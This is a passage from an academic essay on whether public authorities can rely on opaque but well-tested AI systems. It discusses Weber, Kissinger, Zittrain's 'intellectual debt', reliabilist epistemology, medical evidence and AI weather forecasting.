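In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, gave the boldest statement of the attitude these critics oppose. He argued that with enough data, correlation can replace causal models. His example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting links and needed no theory of why one page was better than another. Anderson was writing about science and business, not government. Someone can reject his view of science and still think a government office may act on a well-tested forecast.

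### Weber's tram passenger

The argument seems at first to demand too much, because nobody tests the reasons for most of what they rely on, as Hardwig showed with his list of borrowed beliefs. The German sociologist Max Weber addressed this difficulty in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*. He said that a tram passenger who isn't a physicist has no idea what makes the tram move, and is satisfied that he can count on it to behave as usual. Weber thought that hunters in earlier societies knew far more about their own tools, but that modern people differ from them in knowing, or believing, that they could find out how the tram works if they wanted to.

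Weber called this condition disenchantment. Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, note that his German word, *Entzauberung*, translates more literally as "de-magification". In a disenchanted world no mysterious forces are at work, and people can in principle "master all things by calculation".

Supporters of the argument can draw on Weber to accept that ignorance is normal. The passenger's ignorance does not harm modern authority, because an engineer can explain the motor to him, to a court or to a safety inspector. But if a network is essentially epistemically opaque to human beings, the engineer is in the same position as the passenger, and neither can find out how it works even if they want to.

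Weber's account of disenchantment complicates this argument. He described disenchantment as both the power to calculate and the possibility of finding out how things work. A tram allows both, but people can recalculate a deep network's output without being able to explain it. Campolo and Crawford therefore conclude that deep learning both intensifies disenchantment and challenges it.

Weber's second example fits the argument less well. He bet that if there were economists in the hall, nearly every one would give a different explanation of why money can buy things. Modern societies were therefore already relying on an institution whose own experts disagreed about how it worked. In such cases, people hoped more than knew that they could find out. Still, others could compare and criticise the economists' rival explanations, whereas an official with a network's score may have no explanation to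 examine.

People disagree about how far essential opacity prevents us from finding out about these systems. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen 2026) discusses an editorial in *Science* in which the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West argue that the opportunity to keep AI intelligible is shrinking. If they are right, people can still find out a good deal about these systems, but may lose the chance unless they keep working at it.

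### Kissinger and unexplained authority

Henry Kissinger (2018), the historian and former US secretary of state, brought the argument to a wide public in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an article in *The Atlantic*. He recounts how the printing press allowed empirical knowledge to replace religious doctrine, and the Age of Religion gradually gave way to an Age of Reason. He thought AI might bring a change at least as large, in which people would rely on machines running on data and no philosophy would guide them.

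Kissinger had three worries about AI. It may misread its instructions because it lacks context. It may change how people think, for example by turning a game they played partly to learn into one played only to win. And it may reach its goals without being able to explain why its choices were best. The last worry is the most relevant to public decisions. Kissinger wrote that algorithms, as mathematical interpretations of data, "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them". He thought that people who simply accept the results risk losing the capacity to think for themselves.

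Kissinger's essay describes a society losing its ability to make sense of the world more than one returning to the Middle Ages. He listed the ways civilisations have explained the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. Medieval people had explanations, even if they could not test them, so a society that could no longer interpret its world at all would be something new. Kissinger himself compared its position to that of the Incas when they met the Spanish. His list also fits poorly with the first premise, because authority hardly rested on testable reasons in a century that explained itself by ideology.

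Kissinger's later joint work comes closer to the numbered argument. In 2023 he wrote a newspaper column about ChatGPT with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Wisdom of Crowds' *The People v the Oracle* quotes their claim that people trusted the truths of Enlightenment science because each step of a repeatable experiment was also tested. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, discusses the same column and the idea that the Enlightenment valued transparency over authority. *Genesis* (2024), by Kissinger, Schmidt and the technology consultant Craig Mundie, states the conclusion almost word for word. Publishers Weekly's review quotes their warning of "a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

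Kissinger said little about how this would happen in an office. His examples in 2018 were games, chatbots and driverless cars, and he admitted that he lacked technical competence. He also claimed that AI sets its own objectives, although he wrote later in the essay that a Go program has only one purpose, to win. Its designers chose that purpose. Similarly, an authority that buys a forecasting model chooses what the model will forecast, or lets its supplier choose. People can ask for the reasons behind that choice even when the model is opaque.

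### Intellectual debt

In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Zittrain (2022) explains in more detail how reliance on unexplained results does damage. He begins with medicines. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has long stated that nobody knows how it does so. Companies often find drugs by trying substances on mice and keeping what works. Aspirin was discovered in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, almost a century later. (The date depends on how deep an explanation one wants. The pharmacologist John Vane had shown in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever.)

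Zittrain calls the gap between having an answer and having its explanation "intellectual debt". The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for the future work created by quick fixes that make a system harder to maintain. In 2012, for example, a routine software patch at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. The French allowance programs also carried technical debt after decades of additions. Intellectual debt differs in that nobody may ever have had the explanation, whereas each addition to the French programs once made sense to the person who wrote it.

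The debt can be worth taking on. Zittrain says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. But he worries because machine learning extends the use of unexplained answers from drug discovery to many other fields at once, and he gives three reasons why the debt may become dangerous.

One argument is that people who do not know why a system works struggle to predict how it will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT painted a plastic turtle so that Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle, and a printed patch similarly produced the label "toaster". Zittrain compares a user who relies on a long run of correct answers to a chicken that expects the farmer to keep bringing feed.

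Debts also compound when systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary book about flies cost just over $1.7 million on Amazon. Two sellers were setting their prices by formula. Seller A always charged 0.9983 times seller B's price, and B always charged 1.27059 times A's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a $50 price passes $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Each formula makes sense alone, since A wanted to be slightly cheaper and B probably planned to buy the book from A if anyone ordered it.

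Zittrain notes that the sellers' formulas surely involved no sophisticated machine learning, so opacity did not cause the problem. Because the formulas were simple, Eisen could find the cause with a little division. He would have had a much harder time if the sellers had used two deep networks.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of drugs. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Nobody can try them all, so doctors discover many bad interactions only after the drugs are on sale.

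Public offices could produce similar loops. Suppose a benefits office's model flags a household as a fraud risk, and the flag goes into a shared database. A child welfare model trained on that database treats the flag as a sign of danger, which leads to a visit from a social worker. The visit is also recorded, and the benefits model uses that record. Each office might test its own model and find it accurate, but no office is responsible for the loop.

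Zittrain's third reason concerns research. Companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers that work. If public funders are too, fewer people will look for theories that explain why those answers work. He also argues that a theory lets people notice when it starts to fail, and that without one they lose "the autonomy that comes from knowing what we don't know". Society might eventually rely on what he calls an oracle AI, which people trust whether or not they can audit it. To prevent this, he proposes keeping a "balance sheet" of intellectual debt and letting academics examine the data and algorithms behind widely used systems.

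The comparison with a loan makes Zittrain's version more moderate than Kissinger's, because a loan can be repaid. But the comparison suits medicines better than public decisions. A patient who took aspirin in 1920 got immediate pain relief and lost nothing by the delay in explaining how the drug worked. Someone who is refused housing by a public office needs the reason in time to appeal, and if the model is essentially opaque, an explanation may never come.

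### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford are concerned more with how people talk about deep learning systems than with the systems themselves. They use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents deep learning as both magic, beyond present science, and an accurate guide to who people really are. They find it among experts as well as journalists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called the success of deep learning "a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a reporter wrote of genius and beauty, but Campolo and Crawford see only mathematical optimisation on a scale no human player could match.

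Enchanted determinism arises when the systems succeed, because a high accuracy figure makes the lack of an explanation seem unimportant, or even impressive. This makes it different from ordinary advertising, which covers up a product's failures.

The main example is a 2018 experiment by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used photographs from a dating site on which users had stated their sexual orientation. A deep network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler formula used these to guess the person's orientation. The guesses were right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, while human judges managed 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski found it difficult to explain these results. They suggested the disputed theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation, and described their results as consistent with it.

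Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figure was used in place of a causal explanation. The figure shows that the photographs contained some clue to sexual orientation, but the clue could equally lie in how people choose to present themselves on a dating site. The experiment also used only white faces and recognised only two orientations.

Campolo and Crawford see a similar danger in public life. For example, researchers have built a deep learning system that classifies crimes as gang-related, although databases of gang members are notoriously inaccurate. An accuracy figure for such a system may measure only how well it agrees with the police records. If the records wrongly connect a man with a gang, a system that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. When officials and the public see the system as beyond human understanding, the man can do little to dispute the label, and the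 system's designers can say that they could not have known. Campolo and Crawford call this "power without knowledge".

Campolo and Crawford argue that the mystery comes partly from how people describe these systems, and that better descriptions can reduce it. By that standard Kissinger's essay is an example of enchantment, since he compared humanity facing AI to the Incas facing an awe-inspiring foreign culture. The quotations and case studies that Campolo and Crawford offer as evidence show that researchers and journalists speak of magic, but not how often such talk leads an official to stop asking questions.

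### Oracles and the keeping of scores

Other authors compare opaque systems to an older form of authority, the oracle. The philosopher Rico Hauswald poses the comparison as a question in the title of *Digitale Orakel* ("digital oracles", 2021), a chapter on how AI changes the division of epistemic labour, in which people rely on others to know things for them. An oracle stood outside that arrangement because a priest could report the god's answer but could not examine the god's reasons.

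Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, sees a political resemblance between AI and prophecy. Her book *Prophecy* (2026) traces prediction from ancient oracles to AI. According to *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, the University of Oxford's summary of the book, computer scientists now have the role that oracles had in the ancient world and astrologers had in the Middle Ages. Rulers once asked for predictions about wars and harvests, and today predictions help to decide who gets a loan, a job, a flat or an organ transplant. Writing in *The Economist*, Véliz (2026) grants that the methods are vastly different but argues that AI shares with the seers the function of "dressing up contestable value-laden decisions as facts".

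A transplant list shows what she means. A model may forecast how long each patient would live with a new kidney, but giving the kidney to the patient with the most years to gain rather than the one who has waited longest is a value judgment. If the hospital announces only a ranking, that judgment looks like part of the forecast. This objection does not depend on opacity, since a hospital could hide the same judgment behind a short formula, but opacity makes it easier to hide.

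The comparison with oracles is weakest on scorekeeping, because an authority can store a model's forecasts and later count how many came true, which people could seldom do with an oracle. Herodotus describes one attempt, in which Croesus, the king of Lydia, sent messengers to seven oracles to ask what he was doing on the hundredth day after they left. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron, and Delphi answered correctly. Croesus then asked Delphi whether he should attack Persia, and the oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked, and the war destroyed his own empire.

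The Delphic oracle's one right answer about what Croesus was cooking in a cauldron was poor evidence that it could predict a war, and its prophecy about the war was so vague that a defeat for either side would have fulfilled it. A forecast that a defendant will commit a crime before trial is specific enough to be proved wrong, so people can get the evidence of reliability that Ortmann requires by counting how often such forecasts are right.

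An authority that acts on a forecast often can't check whether the forecast was right. Suppose a court detains the 200 defendants whom a model rates as most dangerous and releases the other 800, of whom 40 commit a crime before trial. The court learns that the model was wrong about 5% of the people it rated as safe, but not how many of the 200 would have committed a crime if released. It could estimate this by releasing some of them, but it bought the model to avoid that risk. Véliz makes a related point when she writes that if we know what someone will do tomorrow, there is a good chance that we are determining their behaviour.

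Opaque models differ from oracles only where someone honestly records how often their predictions are right, which is easier to do for predictions about water mains than about prisoners.

### How open earlier authorities were

The argument also assumes that authorities used to give reasons that others could test, but the historical record is mixed. Sweden gave its people access to official documents in 1766, but the United States did not pass its Freedom of Information Act until 1966. France created a right of access to administrative documents in 1978 and a duty to give reasons for many unfavourable decisions about individuals in 1979, and Britain passed its freedom of information law in 2000. Weber called the official secret the specific invention of bureaucracy. In many countries, then, an office that stopped giving reasons would be returning to the practice of the 1950s rather than to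 that of the oracle at Delphi.

Supporters of the argument have a good partial answer, which is that a secretive office had its reasons in a file or in somebody's memory, so a court, a new law or a historian could bring them to light, but no law can force an office to disclose a reason that nobody has. This answer holds only where officials had reasons and recorded them truthfully, and historians would have to establish how often they did.

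The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) disputes Kissinger's history on different grounds. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, he denies that the Enlightenment has ended. He argues that modern technology spread Enlightenment ideas across the world and has now taken over the Enlightenment's role, so faster technology continues the Enlightenment instead of breaking with it. Hui adds that the Enlightenment was a political movement as well as an intellectual one, and that European powers used their ships and weapons to colonise much of the world. He also recalls Hegel's view that the Enlightenment replaced religious faith with a faith of its own without noticing.

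Hui's objection weakens Kissinger's story more than it weakens the numbered argument. The argument depends only on the claim that public authorities came to owe people reasons, not on an Age of Reason that began with printing and is ending with AI. That claim could be true even if authorities honoured the duty late and unevenly. Hui's point about colonial rule does narrow the first premise, however, because people under colonial rule could seldom demand reasons from the empires that governed them. It is safer to read the premise as describing a standard that some societies adopted and partly met.

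### Which premises depend on evidence

The first premise can be read as a moral and political standard, which historical records cannot refute. It can also be read as an empirical claim about the past, which historians could check by looking at how often offices gave reasons and how often appeals succeeded because a reason proved false. The word "returns" in the conclusion depends on the historical reading. Without that reading, supporters could still say that authorities are failing to meet a standard, but not that they used to meet it.

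The second premise, that opaque systems give results without testable reasons, is partly true by definition, but whether it applies to a given office is an empirical question. It does not apply to COMPAS or the French allowance programs, for example, because their opacity does not come from deep learning. For systems that do use deep networks, the answer depends on how much researchers can learn about their internal workings, which may change as research methods improve.

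The premise that officials replace testing with trust is the most clearly empirical one. An office that treats a score as a tip and then looks for its own evidence has not done this. Another office may follow the score every time, even though a caseworker signs each letter. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving officials wrong outputs and counting how many they catch. They can also check whether anyone measured the system's reliability on local cases before the office began using it.

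Such evidence will not settle whether "regression" is the right word. Someone could accept every premise and still deny that society has gone backwards, arguing that the opaque system makes fewer mistakes about people than the officials who used to explain their decisions.

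## The case for relying on systems that are tested but not explained

Suppose one hospital uses a network that nobody can explain and finds 95 of every 100 tumours. Another relies on doctors who give a reason for each diagnosis, and it finds 85, with the same number of false alarms. For every 1,000 patients with a tumour, the second hospital misses 100 more. People who defend tested but unexplained systems think that anyone who prefers the second hospital should be able to justify that choice to those 100 patients, and that being able to follow the doctors' reasoning is not a good enough justification.

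Defenders of this view may value explanations, but they hold that a person has good reason to believe an output if a reliable method produced it. They also hold that people can find out whether a method is reliable without following its steps.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and called it computational reliabilism. They start from a sceptical problem, which is that nobody can check every step of an essentially opaque simulation. If believing a result required such a check, nobody would have good grounds for believing what these simulations show. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by denying that every step must be checked.

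They adapt a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Someone who sees a cup on the table in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine promises nothing. The version for computers is:

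If S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

On Goldman's account, a person can be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation without having any reason to think it is reliable. Durán and Formanek consider this too lax for science, so they add that anyone who vouches for a way of checking the simulation must be able to defend that method. The checks then need checks of their own. For example, a simulation that needs a random starting point is no better than its random-number generator, so the generator must be checked too. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

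A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore not enough for a public office unless somebody can say how the supplier measured it. The 2026 paper *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* applies the theory to people working with AI. According to the paper, reliability gives a person only "defeasible" reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn.

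### The indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and they do not consider them equally strong.

The first methods are verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation, which compares its results with measurements of the world. Durán and Formanek consider these methods comparatively secure because they rest on mathematics and data.

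Robustness analysis tests whether models built in different ways produce similar results. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with two models, one that followed individual people and one that divided the population into areas linked by travel. Both models produced nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak. The area-based model predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be infected, which the researchers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly. The predicted timing of the peak therefore did not depend on either model's simplifications.

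The history of a technique also matters, because programmers tend to keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed. Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked well in one field may fail in another. Finally, experts choose the assumptions and notice when a result falls outside the plausible range. Their judgment is weak evidence alone because it can be idiosyncratic, but it matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

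The list needs some adjustment for deep networks. Nobody specifies in advance the function that a network will learn, so verification cannot show that it is the right one, and most of the evidence has to come from validation. Robustness is also weaker evidence here, since ten networks trained on the same faulty records may agree only because they share the fault.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and groups the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people. He insists that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. If one picks a criminal and a non-criminal from the photographs at random, the network gives the criminal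 the higher score about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, it did no better than a coin toss, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. But nothing connected that difference to what anyone knows about crime. (The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the data scientist Jevin West suspected that the network had learned to detect smiles.)

Durán contrasts this with BenevolentAI, a system that searches a map of known links between genes, diseases and drugs. It proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The BenevolentAI team accepted limits on the drug's use, and further tests supported the proposal.

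These additions make reliabilism much more plausible, but they also bring it closer to the view it opposes. To dismiss the face classifier, Durán has to draw on knowledge of what causes crime. So his theory still requires people to understand the network's subject, even if they do not understand the network.

### Accuracy before explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already relies on treatments that are tested but not explained. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know the relevant causes almost completely, but doctors seldom know that much. They once prescribed aspirin without knowing for certain why it worked, and they still prescribe lithium that way to steady patients' moods.

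London also argues that trusting explanations has harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons removed the whole breast and much surrounding tissue because a theory of how cancer spreads implied that this would prevent its return. Trials later showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, expecting these to protect them. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was presumably a plausible explanation of why each would work. London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than a theory where knowledge of causes is incomplete, and that insisting on simple models when they are less accurate can lead to deaths.

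One well-known case seems to count against him. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients.

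London replies that the network correctly estimated who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use this estimate to decide who gets that care. He therefore wants regulators to approve a system only for the task on which it has been tested, as they approve a drug for a specific illness, and to require trials that compare patient outcomes under the system with those under current practice.

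This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on choosing the right test. A test on past records would have counted the low scores for asthmatic patients as correct. The researchers spotted the problem because the rule was visible in a simpler, rule-based model trained on the same data. A trial would also have revealed it, but perhaps only after patients were harmed. London's argument is therefore much stronger for a public office that runs such trials than for one that has only an accuracy figure from old records.

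### Using a network to find a claim or to justify it

Sometimes nobody needs to trust the network. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. He argues that opacity matters only in the context of justification.

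His example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities and also by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds were related but did not know how. A team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so the geometry and the signature were probably related. The team then measured how strongly the network's error responded to each geometric quantity. It responded most to the real and imaginary parts of a number μ and to another number λ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they called the natural slope, and conjectured that it largely determines the signature. Their first version of the conjecture was false, but they proved a corrected one. The proof does not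 rely on the network, so it would hold even if the network had been right by accident.

The water company uses its network in the same way when it sends an engineer to dig before replacing a pipe. But Duede agrees with the reliabilists only in part. He writes that opacity is a problem when people treat an output as a finding or base a high-stakes decision on it, as a public office does when it acts on a score alone.

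The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opaque models can even help people understand the world. In her view, the obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She compares a network that recognises skin cancer with the one that guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs. Both are opaque, but the first can add to dermatologists' understanding because they already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease. Little evidence links facial structure to sexual orientation. More research on moles or faces would reduce the uncertainty, but learning how the networks work would not.

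Sullivan's account explains well what was wrong with the face classifiers, but it is less clear that a strong link is enough for understanding. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that people who cannot tell what a network has learned cannot use it to explain anything, however good the evidence about its subject. A dermatologist may know that irregular borders suggest melanoma, but if she cannot tell whether the network used the border or the ruler next to the mole, a correct label adds little to her understanding.

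### Weather forecasting as a public case

The weather forecast is the best public example of reliance on opaque systems. For decades, forecasting agencies have computed it by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and water from an estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. AIFS, a deep network built by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), contains no such equations. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, reports that ECMWF trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018, then adjusted it using more recent operational data. The network forecasts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps, with each step's output becoming input for the next.

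The weather forecasting system still depends on physics, because both the reconstruction of past weather and the estimate from which each forecast starts combine observations with a physical model. Durán's demand for a connection with established science is therefore easier to meet here than in the case of the criminal faces.

Every weather forecast is for a specific time and place, so anyone can check it later. Forecasters compare it with a later estimate of the atmosphere's state and with measurements from balloons, ground stations, satellites and buoys. A common score is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees average 2, but the score is the square root of 6, or about 2.4. An agency makes new forecasts for the whole globe every day, so it soon has an enormous number of results.

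*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the network's medium-range forecasts are as accurate as those ECMWF's physical model, the IFS, makes for 12 to 24 hours less into the future. Its six-day forecast, for example, is about as good as the physical model's forecast for five or five and a half days. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a later version that includes the sea reduced the error in wave height by about 10%. For forecasts several weeks ahead, *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports scores comparable to the physical model's. Its developers entered it in a public competition with weekly real-time forecasts, so no one could adjust the network to fit the results.

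The physical model is sometimes more accurate than the network. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts with measurements at ground stations, and the physical model's raw forecasts were more accurate than the network's in every region and at every range. Forecasters usually correct raw forecasts for known local errors. After one such correction, the two models' one-day forecasts differed significantly in accuracy at only a quarter of the stations, and the physical model was better at 71% of those. In the tropics, the corrected network was more accurate.

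ECMWF made its AI forecasting system, AIFS, operational in February 2025 and in July added a set of 51 parallel forecasts to show the range of possible weather. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, says AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of conventional systems. The review still calls the physical model the backbone of European forecasting, and ECMWF runs it alongside AIFS. The US agency NOAA put its own global AI models into operation in December 2025.

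One might expect a network trained on past weather to fail when the weather breaks a record, which is when people most need a warning. In *Beyond the record* (2026), Zhang and colleagues identified the local records for heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017 and tested how well three AI models forecast later events that broke them. ECMWF's physical model did better, and they concluded that AI models are structurally limited in forecasting unprecedented events.

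Research from October 2026 disputes that conclusion. The three models each gave a single forecast, which can hide extremes. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 38 or 44 degrees, with equal probability, and the record is 42. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 41, so a network trained to minimise that error will not forecast a record. A network that produces many forecasts can put half of them at 44, giving a 50% chance of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compared models that produce many forecasts with ECMWF's set of physical forecasts. The AI models missed far fewer record-breaking heat events, and the probabilities they gave matched how often extremes occurred. *Beyond the record* also rejects the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

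Results also depend on the choice of test. If researchers test forecasts only on record-breaking days, a forecaster who predicts a record every day gets a perfect score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces conflicting results to differences in data, in definitions of an extreme event and in scoring. An earlier comparison, for instance, found AI models slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

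At the end of 2026, AI weather models outperform physical models on many standard scores and on record heat, but the evidence on other extremes is less settled, and physical models still supply the starting conditions. Few meteorologists could say why a network forecasts rain in Lyon on Thursday, but they have very good reason to take the forecast seriously. No other public use of deep learning has such good evidence behind it, partly because weather forecasts are so easy to test. The outcome arrives within days, everybody can observe it, and the forecast does not affect it.

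### Whether human deciders are equally opaque

Defenders of opaque systems often add that officials' reasoning is opaque too. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Philosophers such as John Zerilli and Cameron Buckner infer that human explanations are often stories made up after the decision. They argue that if society accepts such stories from judges and doctors, it is unfair to demand more from machines.

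Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that this equal opacity argument overlooks what people do after they give a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has a motive to follow that reason in future decisions, because her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires someone with even less experience the next day. A post hoc explanation of a network's output has no such effect on the network. It may attribute a risk score to age when the score depended on ethnicity, and the network will go on using ethnicity. Developers could force the network to follow the explanation, but then the explanation would itself be a complete model, which would make the network unnecessary.

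Follow-up experiments partly support Peters. People who had defended the swapped face tended to choose it again later. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people who received false feedback about their own political views often adopted the view wrongly attributed to them. The change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had argued for that view.

These experiments show that giving reasons shapes later behaviour, as Peters says, but the reasons people gave had played no part in their original choice. A claimant who asks why an office refused her last month may still get a false reason, but she can hold the office to that reason in the next case. Peters does not claim that people are always more transparent than machines, and in 2022 he knew of no study that had directly compared how well people's and machines' explanations predict their later decisions.

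A reliabilist compares officials and networks by their error rates. The equal opacity argument shows at most that the reasons people give for a decision are poor evidence of how they made it. An office still has to test both a particular network and the officials it would replace to find out which makes fewer mistakes.

### Government as the management of opacity

Long before they had computers, governments relied on processes that nobody could see in full. In the Crooked Timber post about offices that adopt language models, Schliesser argues that managing this kind of opacity has been part of the art of government since the eighteenth century. A ruler cannot be everywhere, so he appoints officials. He cannot follow everything they do, so the state adds inspectors, auditors and courts, whose own work also needs watching. On this view, a government that uses an opaque model faces a problem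 it already knows and has tools to manage.

In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser traces the idea further back, to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the number of people who help to supply a common labourer with his few possessions "exceeds all computation". Schliesser contrasts this with the work of Gaspard de Prony, who organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables during the French Revolution by giving many workers small sums to do. No worker needed to understand the whole calculation, but a few mathematicians understood it and could check any step.

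An ordinary bureaucracy is more like Prony's workshop than like a deep network. A reader of Schliesser's post pointed out that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why an office reached a decision, but no auditor can yet do the same for a language model. Schliesser largely agrees, and his argument is as much a warning as a defence. Engineers learn from a plane crash by using the wreckage and the flight recorder to find the cause. He writes that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, so institutions that use them will find it harder to learn from failures. He also worries that automation will erode the skills people need to step in when something goes wrong.

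### When conditions change

A system's good record is evidence only of how it will perform in conditions like those in which it was tested. This is the most serious difficulty for reliabilism, because people who do not understand a system may not know which conditions affect its performance.

The two-unit network described earlier is a small example of the problem. Whenever x1 lies between two and four times x2, both of its units are on and it computes 3·x1 − 8·x2. A rival model could apply this formula to every case. If all the test cases lie in that range, the two models get identical scores. For example, both return 1 for (3, 1) and −1 for (5, 2). Outside the range, they can differ. For (3, 2), the network returns −5 and its rival −7, and the test results give no reason to believe one over the other. A person can find where these two models differ by reading their formulas, but nobody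 can do this for a network with hundreds of thousands of local rules.

Training often yields many networks that score equally well in tests but behave differently in use, a problem known as underspecification. Duede argues that, because of this, a track record alone cannot justify belief in a network's reliability. He adds that in some domains, rare events are collectively common, so even a large test set will miss many kinds of them. Scorzato goes further in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024), arguing that every estimate of error rests on assumptions that the data cannot supply, and that people can judge those assumptions only if the model is simple enough to interpret. A network's own confidence score is a poor guide to its reliability, since a network can misclassify a slightly altered image with more than 99% confidence.

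Understanding a system does not guarantee that it will work either. Scorzato himself notes that physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering where they fail, and few theories are easier to interpret. Similarly, the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket had a higher horizontal speed, and about 37 seconds after launch a number became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Engineers could inspect every line of the code, but nobody had checked whether it suited the new flight path. Because the code was intelligible, though, investigators could find the exact instruction that failed, which made a repair possible.

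Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds to a related objection from Humphreys, that a single grave error can destroy a system's claim to reliability even if it barely changes the system's average performance. Durán answers that reliability depends on the conditions in which a system is used. A face recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks during a pandemic. Its users should then suspend their trust until people stop wearing masks or the developers have built and tested a version that can handle them, but they need not conclude that the system was never reliable.

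That advice works when people can see the change, as they can with masks. Durán's example of NarxCare, an American system that flags possible misuse of prescription drugs, is a harder case. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' medicines were registered under her name. No condition had visibly changed, but the designers had not thought of pets. Durán would let doctors and the wider community debate and override such results, which here means someone must look at Kathryn's records before acting on the flag.

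Reliabilists can offer three safeguards. First, an office can monitor the system by comparing new cases with the tested ones and checking outputs against outcomes as they arrive. Second, it can stress-test the system under unfamiliar conditions. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues, for example, removed all strong tropical cyclones from a weather network's training data and found that it then failed to forecast the most violent ones, though it could learn about them from storms in another ocean. They found this limit without explaining how the network worked. Third, an office can restrict the system to tested uses and keep an alternative ready, as ECMWF does with its physical model.

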